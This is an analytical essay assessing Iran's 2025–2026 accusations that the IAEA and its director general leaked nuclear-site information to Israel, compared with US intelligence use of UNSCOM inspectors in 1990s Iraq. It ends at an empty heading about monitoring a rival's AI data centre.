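Outsiders have certainly obtained confidential IAEA documents before. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that the IAEA told member states on 31 May that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Grossi said this had happened some years earlier. Neptune Prime's *Documents seized by Iran suggest IAEA 'Instrument for Israel'* reports that, when asked whether these were Iranian papers that Israel had seized and handed over, he said no and mentioned documents from member states and the agency's own assessments. If Iran's intelligence service could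 obtain such documents, Israel's probably could too. This makes Iran's fear of leaks more reasonable, but it also means Israel would not have needed Grossi's help to get them.

### The names of scientists

The Fars report of 10 June also claimed that the agency had given Israel the names of scientists who were later assassinated. The report appeared three days before the war, so it must refer to earlier killings. Iranian officials had made similar accusations since 2012, but now they claimed to have documentary proof. None of the published pages is known to contain a list of Iranian scientists.

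After the war, Iranian officials made the charge against Grossi personally. On 5 July, Ebrahim Rasouli, an adviser to the speaker of parliament, told a Lebanese television channel that Grossi had shared scientists' names with Israel, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025). Grossi became head of the agency in late 2019, so he could not have used that position to expose the men who died between 2010 and 2012. Fakhrizadeh died during Grossi's tenure, but the Security Council had publicly named him in 2007.

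Israel's military named eleven of the scientists who died in June 2025, and press reports bring the total to almost 20, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. The institute links them to work on nuclear weapons, which Iran denies having done. Israel had held files from Iran's weapons organisation since 2018, so it probably knew more about these people than the IAEA did.

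### Grossi's dealings with Israel

Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, wrote on 12 June that the documents proved Grossi's "full cooperation and close coordination" with Israel and that he had "fully implemented" its orders. Its main evidence was the 2016 letter. At the time, Grossi chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which governments coordinate controls on nuclear exports. He did not run the inspections in Iran, and he became head of the IAEA more than three years later.

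The letter refers to "recent developments", which Iranian media connected with an Iranian missile test around that time. Even if they are right, it was normal for an Israeli ambassador to raise such a test with the chairman of an export control group. A request for a meeting does not show that the two met or what they discussed, let alone that Grossi followed orders.

Iran has some reason to think that the agency's approach changed under Grossi. The Jerusalem Post reports that his predecessor, Amano, was slow to act on the archive material Israel supplied in 2018, while Grossi pressed Iran harder about it. Israeli intelligence therefore influenced the questions the agency asked. But the agency reviewed the documents itself and found traces of uranium at undeclared sites, so its case no longer depended on Israel's claims.

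In a post quoted by TRT World, foreign ministry spokesman Baqaei hinted at another motive by asking whether an official seeking to lead the UN should behave this way. Grossi is a candidate for UN secretary-general, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto him. He therefore has reason to please Washington, but also Moscow and Beijing, which voted against the Board's June 2025 resolution on Iran. His candidacy does not explain why he would secretly serve Israel.

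Some of the later accusations are false. In November 2026, Mohammad Reza Naghdi, an adviser to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, called Grossi Israeli, though he is Argentine. Infobae's *El régimen de Irán volvió a amenazar a Rafael Grossi* (2026) reports that Naghdi also warned that Grossi would get what he deserved, but did not specify what that meant.

### Microchips in inspectors' shoes

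Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of parliament's national security committee, first made the claim about hidden devices in remarks that Fars published on 12 July 2025. He said Iran found microchips in inspectors' shoes "every time" it searched them at nuclear facilities, according to Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025). He did not name an inspector, describe a chip or say what it did. Later that month, the newspaper Kayhan also wrote of spying devices hidden in inspectors' belongings, as Iran International's *'IAEA is eye of Mossad and CIA,' Supreme Leader's daily says* (2025) reports, but it added no new evidence.

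Iranian guards did search inspectors, and in September 2021 the agency called incidents involving its inspectors in Iran "unacceptable" after diplomats said that guards had searched women on its staff inappropriately. The Algemeiner's *IAEA Calls Iran's Treatment of Watchdog's Inspectors 'Unacceptable'* (2021) places one of these searches at Natanz. The searches make it harder to believe that a spying operation would keep hiding equipment in the same place, because the inspectors' supposed handlers would have known after the first discovery that the method did not work.

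Iran handled an earlier suspicion very differently. In November 2019, Salehi, then head of the AEOI, said that guards had found an inspector with "suspicious material" the previous month and that her explanations had not convinced them. Press TV's *Iran views IAEA inspector's possession of suspicious material as 'industrial sabotage'* (2019) quotes his accusation. He described a particular person and an approximate date, so the agency had a specific accusation to answer, whether or not he was right. If Iran had found chips on every inspector, it could have shown one to the Board and used Article 9 to reject the inspectors carrying them. Nabavian's claim is very unlikely to be true as he stated it. At most, guards may once have found a small electronic part, such as a retailer's tracking tag, and misunderstood what it was.

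Nabavian also asked how the outside world had learned of Natanz, and suggested that the sources were satellites, spies and the IAEA. An exiled opposition group revealed the plant in August 2002, before IAEA inspectors had visited it. He also complained that Western states get their main statistics on Iran from Grossi. This is largely true, but the statistics come from the agency's regular reports to its members.

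### The strike on the test room

Eslami made a more specific accusation at a conference in Tehran on 16 November 2025. Sputnik's *Iranian Official Accuses IAEA of Tipping Israel Off About Nuclear Sites* (2025) quotes him as saying that Israel's first target in June was the plant that made fuel for the Tehran research reactor. He said the building contained a test room that Iran had equipped with the agency's help, and "it was exactly that room that was attacked". He asked how Israel could have struck so precisely except by misusing IAEA information.

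Eslami gave no evidence that the information came from the agency. The agency could have been the source, since its staff had helped to equip the room and it receives design information about nuclear facilities under the safeguards agreement. But the people who built the room or worked in it also knew where it was, as did anyone they had told. No independent damage assessment appears to confirm that Israel aimed at this room.

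Eslami had not raised the point during the war. The IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reproduces four letters that he sent Grossi between 13 and 22 June. They list attacks on Natanz, Fordow, Khondab and several parts of the Esfahan complex, but do not mention a test room. He called Grossi an accomplice for ignoring earlier warnings and failing to condemn the attacks. He did not accuse him of leaking anything, although Fars had published its story three days before the first letter. Eslami may have learned about the damage to the room later, but he had good reason to mention the alleged theft of Iran's letters when he wrote to the man whom Iranian media blamed for it.

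Grossi called such accusations "lies" that November. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said that the attacked sites and much of what happened inside them were publicly known. This is a good answer to the charge that the agency revealed the sites, but it does not fully answer Eslami, whose argument concerned a single room that an outsider could not have identified from a map.

Israel had its own ways to find such a room, though it has not published a full account of its sources. In *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, the research institute RUSI notes that Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason it decided to strike. UA.News' *Iran sets condition for IAEA inspections of nuclear sites* reports that Israeli operatives in Iran helped identify air defences, missile launchers and senior commanders during the June war. IAEA inspectors do not visit air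 defence batteries or track military commanders, so Israel clearly had sources independent of the agency, and those sources could have covered nuclear sites too.

In late November 2026, the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said that the supreme leader had ordered reforms because recent incidents had exposed serious gaps in the country's intelligence system. Ghalibaf was not discussing the test room, but his admission fits better with a foreign service that had agents inside Iran than with one that relied on inspectors in Vienna.

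### The agency's findings as grounds for war

Iran's complaint about the agency's published findings has more substance, and it doesn't involve a secret leak. On 21 November 2024, the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of the unresolved questions about Iran's programme. He delivered it on 31 May 2025. The agency concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, and that these had been part of a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. But it had "no credible indication" that such a programme still existed.

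On 12 June, the Board found that Iran's lack of cooperation "constitutes non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement. MyJoyOnline gives the vote as 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked early the next morning. Nothing in the IAEA's text of the resolution authorises force. The Board stressed its support for a diplomatic solution and put off the formal report to the Security Council.

Baqaei argued in his post of 19 June that Western governments had used Grossi's "absolutely biased" report as the basis for the resolution, which Israel then used as a "final pretext" for war. He was angry about an interview in which Grossi had just said that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. Baqaei believed Grossi had obscured this until it was too late.

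Grossi answered that his report "could never be conceived as a justification" for military action. According to Stickings in *UN nuclear chief Grossi denies Iranian blame for war*, he called it absurd to describe the report as a green light for an attack. Grossi is right that his report gave Israel no legal authority to attack. But he cannot stop a government from using an accurate report in an argument he rejects.

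The dates alone do not prove that the resolution caused the attack. Israel could not have planned an air campaign of that size and placed operatives inside Iran in a single day. It might have timed the attack to benefit from the Board's finding, or might have attacked that week anyway. RUSI doubts that the gaps in the agency's knowledge triggered the strikes, and says it is far from clear that full transparency would have prevented them.

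The findings have nonetheless been used to defend the attacks. An editorial in the American newspaper The Jewish Press, *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), argues that the reason for the strikes was Iran's roughly 440 kg of highly enriched uranium and its refusal to account for it. Inspectors had measured and reported this uranium as part of their normal work. A newspaper does not speak for a government, but the editorial uses the inspectors' findings in the way Iran complains about.

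This differs from espionage because Israel did not need stolen information. The Board published its resolution and Grossi's report on 12 June, so anyone could read and cite them. If Iran is right, the harm came from accurate findings that governments were free to use as they liked.

Iran's charge of bias is weaker against the agency's staff than against its Board. RUSI sees some truth in Iran's complaint about politics on the Board, since the United States and three European governments proposed the resolution and many members did not support it. But it separates the Board's politics from the report, whose concerns the agency had documented for years under several directors general. Iran could also have made the report less useful to its enemies by explaining the uranium traces. As another remedy, RUSI suggests giving safeguarded facilities stronger protection against attack in international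 law, though it notes that this would rule out force even against an imminent danger.

Baqaei repeated the complaint on 11 September 2026, after the second war had begun. He called the agency a "link in a chain" that connects technical reports to political justification and then to war, according to Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026). The same objection applies here, because a report can help an attacker even if its author took no part in the attack.

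### The complaint of March 2026

In March 2026, during the second war, Iran's mission in Vienna accused Grossi of revealing sensitive information about the location of nuclear sites and material. The Spanish news aggregator Menéame quotes the mission as saying that this violated the safeguards agreement and the agency's Statute, and could make the agency legally responsible. Menéame does not quote the remark the mission objected to, and no public account seems to identify it clearly.

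Grossi discussed such matters publicly in an interview with the Associated Press, quoted by The Jerusalem Post. He said that inspectors had been unable to confirm or rule out "that the material is there" with the agency's seals still in place, and he called his statement "our best estimate". He may have given the interview after Iran's complaint, so it cannot be taken as the cause. But it illustrates the difficulty, because the agency could know about its seals only from earlier inspections.

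Iran had objected to Grossi's public remarks before. In the letter of 13 June 2025, Eslami complained that Grossi had said "very, very destructive force is needed" to affect a facility. Iran was concerned that attackers could use what he said, even if he had not intended to help them.

Much of the general information was already public by March 2026. The agency had named Natanz, Fordow and Esfahan in its reports for years, and Israel and the United States had bombed all three. The AP wrote that some of the uranium enriched to 60% had presumably been at Natanz when Israel attacked in June 2025. In the same report, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told journalists that the attackers had just struck Natanz again, while Grossi said he had no indication of this. If Grossi merely named one of these sites, he revealed little, but he may have revealed a great deal if he identified a particular tunnel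 or store.

The confidentiality rules support Iran on one point, because an interview does not meet Article 5's conditions for publication, which include the consent of the states concerned. Grossi probably broke the rule if he disclosed a location that the agency knew only from inspections and had not lawfully published, but probably not if he repeated public information or interpreted a commercial satellite image.

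A disclosure by the head of the agency could also have helped attackers looking for the uranium, by making them more confident in what their own intelligence services suspected. But inspectors had not verified the material since June 2025, so Grossi's information was out of date and Iran could have moved the uranium. There is no evidence that anyone chose a target because of what he said. Iran's complaint still deserves a proper answer, which would require comparing his exact words with what the agency had already published.

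### From the 2025 law to the Security Council

The 2025 law affected inspections that Iran's safeguards agreement required, whereas in 2021 and 2022 Iran had ended only monitoring that went beyond the agreement. Parliament approved the law less than a day into the ceasefire, and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it on 2 July. It suspended cooperation with the IAEA until Iran received assurances about its sovereignty, the safety of its facilities and scientists, and its claimed right to enrich uranium. RUSI observes that it is unclear who could give such assurances. Iran expelled the inspectors on 4 July, according to the Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*.

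Just over two months later, on 9 September, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi and Grossi reached a deal in Cairo to readmit inspectors under new rules. Araghchi described it as an understanding on how Iran would carry out its safeguards obligations after the attacks (Press TV, 2025). Nabavian called it a "cursed agreement" (Iran International, *Iran lawmaker calls Grossi a Mossad agent, urges arrest*). Inspectors returned to many undamaged facilities that autumn.

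*IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement in response to the Board's demand on 20 November 2025 for information about its enriched uranium. The Board's vote explains the cancellation better than a fear of spies does. Iran had reacted the same way to the Board's censure in June 2022. Its leaders already knew of the alleged Israeli documents when they accepted the Cairo deal, and they announced no new discovery about inspectors that would explain the reversal.

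Iran's security argument became much stronger when the second war began in February 2026. A ceasefire took effect in April, and the United States and Iran signed an interim deal in mid-June. According to NPR's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran*, Grossi said on 24 June that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under this deal, but an Iranian diplomat insisted that they could come only after a final deal. CNC TV Granma's *Irán acusa a la OIEA de compartir información con sus adversarios* reports that fighting resumed in July.

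On 10 June, the IAEA Board stated by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement on its own, according to the IAEA text. On 9 September, it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. That day, Iran rejected routine inspections under continuous attack as "irrational" and "materially impracticable" (Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026)). In October, Grossi asked the Security Council for immediate access, which he said Iran was legally obliged to give, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

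Iran's best argument against readmitting inspectors is that their findings could help to identify new targets. The United States sits on the Board and receives the agency's reports, so it would lawfully learn much of what inspectors found. ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an Iranian account of the November 2026 Board meeting, sets out this fear, which is reasonable while American leaders threaten further strikes. If inspectors located the missing uranium and the agency reported where it was, a Board member planning an attack would know where to strike.

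The agency might reduce this risk by limiting or delaying what it reports about locations. In November 2025, Grossi had already shown some willingness to negotiate how and when inspectors would see the uranium, to address Iran's concerns about secrecy. But the Board needs enough detail to judge whether the material is still in peaceful use, and some of its members would be unlikely to accept an assurance without that detail. Iran may also want to hide the uranium for reasons other than protecting it, though its security concern can still be sincere.

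### Eslami's accusation and the demand for a condemnation

In a November 2026 interview with the Russian channel RT, Eslami called Grossi an "obedient agent" of Iran's adversaries and accused him of giving them sensitive information, according to Al-Ahed News' *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran's Adversaries*. He did not identify any information, document or recipient. The agency did not immediately reply.

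Eslami was responding to American threats against Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. The site is a poor example of a leak because inspectors had not been able to enter it. Grossi had mentioned new activity there based on satellite images, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had also seen construction in such images. Israel also had its own intelligence on the site, which the head of the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, gave to American officials in July 2026, according to a CNN report cited in Vesti.ru's *Директор "Моссада" передал США разведданные о горе Пикакс в Иране*. Baqaei denied that there was a nuclear facility at the mountain. If that is true, the agency had no safeguards information about it to pass on.

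Eslami's accusation is stronger if he meant Grossi's public statements and reports, which do reach Iran's enemies, but publishing them does not make Grossi anyone's agent. If Eslami meant that Grossi passed information secretly, he has offered no evidence of it.

Eslami undermined the charge himself on 29 November. At an exhibition in Tehran, he said that the agency could not demand inspections of threatened or bombed sites while unwilling to condemn the attacks. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that he also said Iran had no problem readmitting inspectors to all its facilities, as before the war. But condemning the attacks would not stop a director general from leaking secrets. If Eslami believed that Grossi was passing inspection data to Israel, he would need safeguards on the data, different inspectors or a different director general before letting inspectors return.

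The two sides also disagree about whether Grossi has already condemned the attacks. RUSI says he has done so repeatedly. Dawn reported that Gharibabadi, now deputy foreign minister, wrote in June 2026 that Grossi never had. They may mean different things by "condemn". In his reports on the war in Ukraine, Grossi has objected to attacks on nuclear sites without blaming Russia, while Iran wants him to condemn the United States and Israel. He could use stronger language, but a formal condemnation by the agency's governing bodies would need the support of member states, several of which back the attackers.

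The safeguards agreement does not make inspections conditional on such a statement. Iran does have a serious political grievance, since it accepted inspections and two nuclear-armed states bombed the inspected sites anyway. Pezeshkian raised this with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, in 2025 and asked what guarantee there was against new attacks even if Iran cooperated, but the agency cannot give such a guarantee.

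By 2 December 2026, inspectors had not returned to Iran's key sites. The agency could not say what had happened to the uranium and did not know the exact location of an underground enrichment plant near Esfahan that Iran had announced the year before. According to The Jewish Press, Iran had told the agency that nothing would change "until the root causes of the present situation are addressed".

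## Iraq in the 1990s, where inspectors were used for spying

In the 1990s, Iraq accused UN weapons inspectors of spying for the United States, and in January 1999 American officials admitted that part of the accusation was true. The inspectors belonged to the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA did the same work on Iraq's nuclear programme. Iran's accusations resemble Iraq's, so the earlier case is a guide to how a government can misuse an inspectorate and what evidence that leaves.

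### UNSCOM's dependence on governments

Iraq hid its weapons from the start. In 1991, inspectors had to chase trucks to photograph the uranium enrichment equipment on them. To follow such movements, they needed aerial photographs and people who could interpret them. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who joined UNSCOM that year, explains in the FRONTLINE television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that such people work for governments, usually in intelligence.

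The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane and its crew. In January 1999, TIME reported that UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, said at least 40 other countries had also contributed. Russia sent a senior KGB officer. Butler's predecessor, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, says in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000) that the staff were "to a high degree, on loan from member governments" because the Security Council did not want a permanent bureaucracy. UNSCOM's spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, told the Yale-UN Oral History (2001) that he, "like most of the people", came from outside the UN.

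*US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reports that Ekeus tried to control the risk with a contract in which inspectors promised never to reveal their findings to their governments. But many of them expected to return to jobs in those governments. David Kay, an American who led inspections in 1991, called the arrangement "a bargain with the devil."

The risk grew after August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and revealed how much Iraq was still hiding. The units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam. Anyone who eavesdropped on them to find weapons would therefore also learn how he was protected, and the United States wanted him out of power.

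### The eavesdropping that Ekeus approved

Ritter asked Israel to supply radio scanners, and in 1996 Ekeus approved what he called "special collection missions". Inspectors recorded the communications of Iraq's security forces, and analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted them. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999 in which American officials confirmed this. The results arrived too late to help inspectors during a search, but they revealed Iraq's methods of concealment.

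UNSCOM quickly lost control of the intelligence it collected. In September 1996, Ekeus complained in a memo to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had carried out three missions since January and had been "denied access to the data" from them, as Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post on 6 January. In March 1998, the United States took over the whole operation, automated it, and let only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, see the results.

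The reasons for the takeover are disputed. Ritter said Washington had bullied Britain and Israel into withdrawing, and that UNSCOM had received no briefings by the time he resigned that August. American officials replied that automation protected inspectors, whom Iraq might have caught carrying the scanners. They also said they had cut off only Ritter, because his security record worried them. Butler called it "completely false" that he had handed such a function to the Americans. The officials said they gave UNSCOM everything relevant to its work and kept the rest. UNSCOM could not check this itself, and its staff became so suspicious that the Americans invited them to the National Security Agency to see the raw material.

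The US government changed its public position within two days. On 6 January, State Department spokesman James Rubin denied that the United States had worked with UNSCOM "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, pointed out that his denial did not rule out an operation that looked for weapons and also produced information useful against Saddam. By 8 January, officials were confirming such an operation and calling the additional information a bonus.

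The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, is a less useful source. His confidants told Gellman that he had convincing evidence of the spying, but a day later his spokesman said he had "no evidence of any kind". Some of his advisers wanted Butler to resign, which gave them a motive to spread the story. The officials' admission is more credible because it embarrassed their own government.

### The operation hidden in the camera network

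A second operation is more relevant to Iran's fears about cameras. Gellman (1999) reported on 2 March that American intelligence had also used UNSCOM's monitoring cameras as cover for eavesdropping on the ordinary Iraqi army, without telling Ekeus or Butler. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* stresses that this operation had nothing to do with UNSCOM's search for banned weapons.

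UNSCOM had monitored distant factories and laboratories by camera since 1993, and inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. The Arms Control Association's *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq* reports that about 150 cameras sent live images. The cameras apparently did what UNSCOM wanted, but according to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who installed and maintained the network were intelligence operatives who fitted the relays with equipment that could intercept military communications.

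UNSCOM's own staff noticed that something was wrong. Its director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the network's chief designer, who told UNSCOM little about his work. Washington eventually recalled the colonel. Some technical staff detected unexplained transmissions but could not find their source. Gellman's sources said that the CIA had informed Duelfer so that headquarters would not interfere, but Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

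The report rests on anonymous officials and classified documents, and the American government did not confirm it. Ekeus told Gellman, "I think it can't be true", because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have found anything unusual. The objection is serious, though the Iraqis might have missed a well-hidden device. But Gellman gave dates, job descriptions and the names of UNSCOM officials, and spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House all declined to repeat their earlier categorical denials. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the White House's David Leavy insisted that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM find hidden weapons, but he refused to comment on whether UNSCOM had been left uninformed.

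The operation probably took place, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the eavesdropping that Ekeus approved. Ekeus later became more critical. In The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*, he said the United States had wanted to learn about Iraq's security services, its conventional forces and Saddam's whereabouts. He did not make clear which incidents took place under him and which under Butler. Ritter suggested, without offering proof, that CIA officers on an inspection team might have organised a coup attempt in June 1996.

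Iran may have known of the spying before the public did. Gellman's sources said that an Iranian agent in Baghdad had noticed encrypted transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans seemed to be eavesdropping from the UN's Baghdad headquarters. Britain intercepted the message and asked the Americans about it in May 1997. If this is right, Iran's intelligence service had its own reason to distrust UN inspectors long before Iran accused the IAEA.

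### The air strikes of December 1998

The United States and Britain bombed Iraq from 16 to 19 December 1998, in Operation Desert Fox, to punish it for obstructing inspections. UNSCOM had withdrawn its staff just before. Inspectors were soon accused of helping to choose the targets.

William Arkin, an independent defence analyst, made the most specific version of this charge in a Washington Post article of 17 January 1999. He wrote that the folders UNSCOM had compiled to inspect particular buildings "became the basis for the targeting folders" of pilots and missile crews. Arkin had the target list and had communicated with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. His article later circulated with one by Weiner (1999) in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*.

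By Arkin's count, 49 of the 100 targets belonged to the regime, including palaces, secret police and guard units, and only 13 had to do with chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The bombers hit separate barracks of units that UNSCOM had studied for their role in hiding weapons. UNSCOM monitored all the suspected missile plants on the list by camera and had catalogued equipment there that Iraq could not replace. The American commander, Anthony Zinni, had insisted on targets that planners could identify with great certainty, which made such detailed knowledge more valuable.

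The target list does not show where each piece of information came from, however. The United States had its own satellites and agents, and it had bombed some of the same sites in 1991. Lynch said it was unclear whether the eavesdropping had influenced the choice of targets. Officials conceded to TIME that the intercepts could provide details on possible targets, but one, who had an interest in playing the matter down, said they had helped "only moderately". The list also left out suspected chemical and biological plants. According to the Arms Control Association, the defence secretary, William Cohen, said this was because of the risk to civilians. Arkin disagreed and wrote that planners could not locate the actual weapons precisely enough.

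The United States held information from UNSCOM's work and bombed many of the organisations that UNSCOM had investigated. Some of this information probably helped the planners. Nobody has publicly established that a particular building was bombed because of an inspector or an intercept, or that the planners needed either.

If Arkin is right about the folders, ordinary inspection work was useful to the bombers even without any hidden device. Inspectors and the people who plan bombing raids both need to know which buildings matter and what is inside them. UNSCOM could have compiled those folders even if it had kept every American technician away from its cameras.

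### The end of UNSCOM and the rules for UNMOVIC

The press reports came after Iraq had stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, so they did not cause the breakdown, but they made it much harder to repair. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* judged that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. Butler announced on 4 February 1999 that he would not seek another term. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999, but Iraq did not let inspectors back in until November 2002.

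Iraq's accusation of spying was partly true, but Iraq was also dishonest about its weapons and used the accusation as a pretext for keeping inspectors away from what it was hiding. According to British figures in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (Hatt, 2001), an essay by a former British member of UNSCOM, the commission destroyed 48 Scud missiles and 690 tonnes of chemical agents despite Iraq's obstruction.

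UNMOVIC's staff were UN employees. The resolution that created it required its staff to be international civil servants from as many countries as possible, and the UN Charter forbids such staff to take instructions from any government. Hatt expects intelligence analysts to stay in touch with their old services, and advises an inspectorate to pay their salaries itself so that they know whom they work for.

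Iraqi money paid for UNMOVIC. Ekeus pointed out that it had paid for UNSCOM too, first from frozen assets and later from oil revenue. But UNSCOM had also accepted staff, aircraft and technical services from governments, which gave them influence over its work that its budget did not show. UNMOVIC depended less on such help because it could pay its own staff from oil revenue.

UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, wanted a one-way flow of intelligence, in which governments could give inspectors information but would get nothing in return beyond the reports to the Security Council. This ruled out joint operations like those of 1996, but it did not stop a Council member from using the reports. Like Ekeus, Blix could not see inside a government's intelligence service. UNMOVIC worked under the new rules in Iraq only briefly, because it withdrew in March 2003, just before the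 American-led invasion.

### How the IAEA in Iran compares

| | UNSCOM in Iraq | The IAEA in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Largely on loan from governments, including intelligence officers | Mainly the agency's own employees; Iran can reject an inspector |
| Equipment | American technicians installed and maintained the camera network | Commercial cameras that the agency checks and services |
| Intelligence | Governments supplied it and also collected it jointly with inspectors | Governments supply it; no joint collection in Iran is known |
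| Recordings | Sent by radio to a UN centre in Baghdad from 1996 | Encrypted; stored in Iran since February 2021 |

The IAEA is staffed differently from UNSCOM, but not entirely. Some governments lend the IAEA experts and pay their salaries, and a permanent employee can also work secretly for a foreign intelligence service. The agency has confidentiality rules, but so did UNSCOM. Iran has the right to reject inspectors, a protection that Iraq lacked.

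Governments also help develop the agency's equipment, and an American weapons laboratory teaches the design of its newer cameras. A foreign intelligence service might use such links to study a camera. In Iraq, however, American operatives physically controlled a countrywide network and could return to it by citing maintenance. There is no public evidence that foreign government technicians had that kind of access to the cameras in Iran.

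The biggest difference between the Iraqi and Iranian cases is in the control of recordings. UNSCOM's switch from tape to radio gave the Americans a reason to build relay stations near Iraqi military communications. The cameras in Iran apparently had no such network, so there would have been no cover for a similar operation.

The IAEA resembles UNSCOM most in its use of governments' intelligence. Its November 2011 report on Iran's suspected weapons work drew on information from more than ten member states, and the agency later investigated sites that appeared in the archive Israel had taken. Governments can use such information to steer the agency towards questions that suit them, and may then learn from an inspector's visit whether they were right. The agency can also reject the intelligence it receives. In March 2003, its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that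 documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, which contradicted an American argument for war.

### The IAEA's own leaks

Restricted IAEA reports have reached the press for decades, and the early leaks of reports on Iran fit that pattern. Around 1988, the German magazine Der Spiegel ran a long article on a classified safeguards report, which gave the impression that nuclear material was going missing in many places. Many officials from member states can read such reports, so it is usually unclear whether a leak came from the agency or from a government. A leaked report contains much less information than the recordings and inspectors' notes behind it.

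In December 2004, the Washington Post reported that the United States had intercepted dozens of telephone calls between ElBaradei, the head of the agency, and Iranian diplomats, and that officials were searching them for grounds to remove him. Officials who had read the transcripts told the newspaper they had found no evidence of misconduct. The episode supports Iran's fear that what it tells the agency may reach Washington. It also weakens the idea that the head of the agency serves Washington, because the Americans wanted to replace him.

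No public case appears to prove that an IAEA inspector secretly gave confidential data from Iran to a foreign service. The closest parallels come from Iraq. In June 1981, days after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, an American inspector named Roger Richter resigned and told a US Senate committee that the agency's safeguards there were inadequate. He spoke openly and after the attack, so his testimony could not have guided it.

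In a more troubling case, Ekeus told Gellman, American team leaders on one of the first controversial inspections of 1991 reported their findings directly to Washington until he put a stop to it. He did not name the inspection, but it may have been the search for nuclear documents in Baghdad that September, which Kay led for the IAEA. If so, an IAEA team has already done part of what Iran alleges, though in Iraq and while the United States was threatening force to protect the inspectors.

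### What the precedent proves

Rubin argued in 1999 that Iraq was "a unique case in history" and no precedent for other inspections, because other countries accept arms control voluntarily. That is a good reason to expect less intrusive inspections elsewhere, but it does not make a government less willing to spy. American officials said they had considered the risk that spying would discredit international arms control, and went ahead because they thought discovery was unlikely. American or Israeli officials might make the same choice about another country that mattered as much to them.

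The history of UNSCOM therefore makes some of Iran's claims more plausible. It most supports the general fear that a foreign service might place a person or a device inside an inspectorate without its leaders' knowledge. It gives much less support to the claims that Grossi takes orders from Israel, since Gellman's sources said that the Americans had hidden the spying from UNSCOM's chairmen. It also gives little support to the theory that cameras guided the attack on Karaj, because the operation in Iraq listened to military communications through relay stations, and the cameras at Karaj apparently had none.

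UNSCOM's history also weakens the agency's denials. According to his associates, Butler said that, if the reports were true, he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers". The head of an inspectorate can honestly deny an operation and still be wrong. When Grossi rejects a charge "categorically", his denial is good evidence of what he knows but weaker evidence of what a member of his staff or a supplier may have done.

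A plausible accusation still needs evidence of its own. Suppose that someone who knows about UNSCOM thinks there is a 10% chance that a foreign service was misusing the IAEA's equipment in Iran. Attackers then hit a workshop that has IAEA cameras. The agency monitored nearly every important site, so the target was likely to have cameras either way, say 95% likely with misuse and 90% without it. The estimate should rise only to about 10.5%. If Iran had instead found a transmitter in a camera, and such a find was a hundred times more likely with misuse than without it, the estimate should rise to about 92%. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would also make the attack weak evidence of misuse and the transmitter strong evidence.

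The case against the United States in Iraq rested on Ekeus's 1996 memo, which described missions and missing data, and on Ritter's first-hand account, rather than on such coincidences. American officials also confirmed much of it. All of this happened within about three years of the first mission. Iran has been making its accusations since at least 2011, but no inspector, agency official or foreign intelligence officer is known to have given a comparable account. That does not clear the agency, because an operation in Iran could have stayed secret for longer. But Iraq is only a precedent, and Iran still needs a document, a device or a witness to support its own claims.

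## What monitors could reveal about a rival's AI data centre

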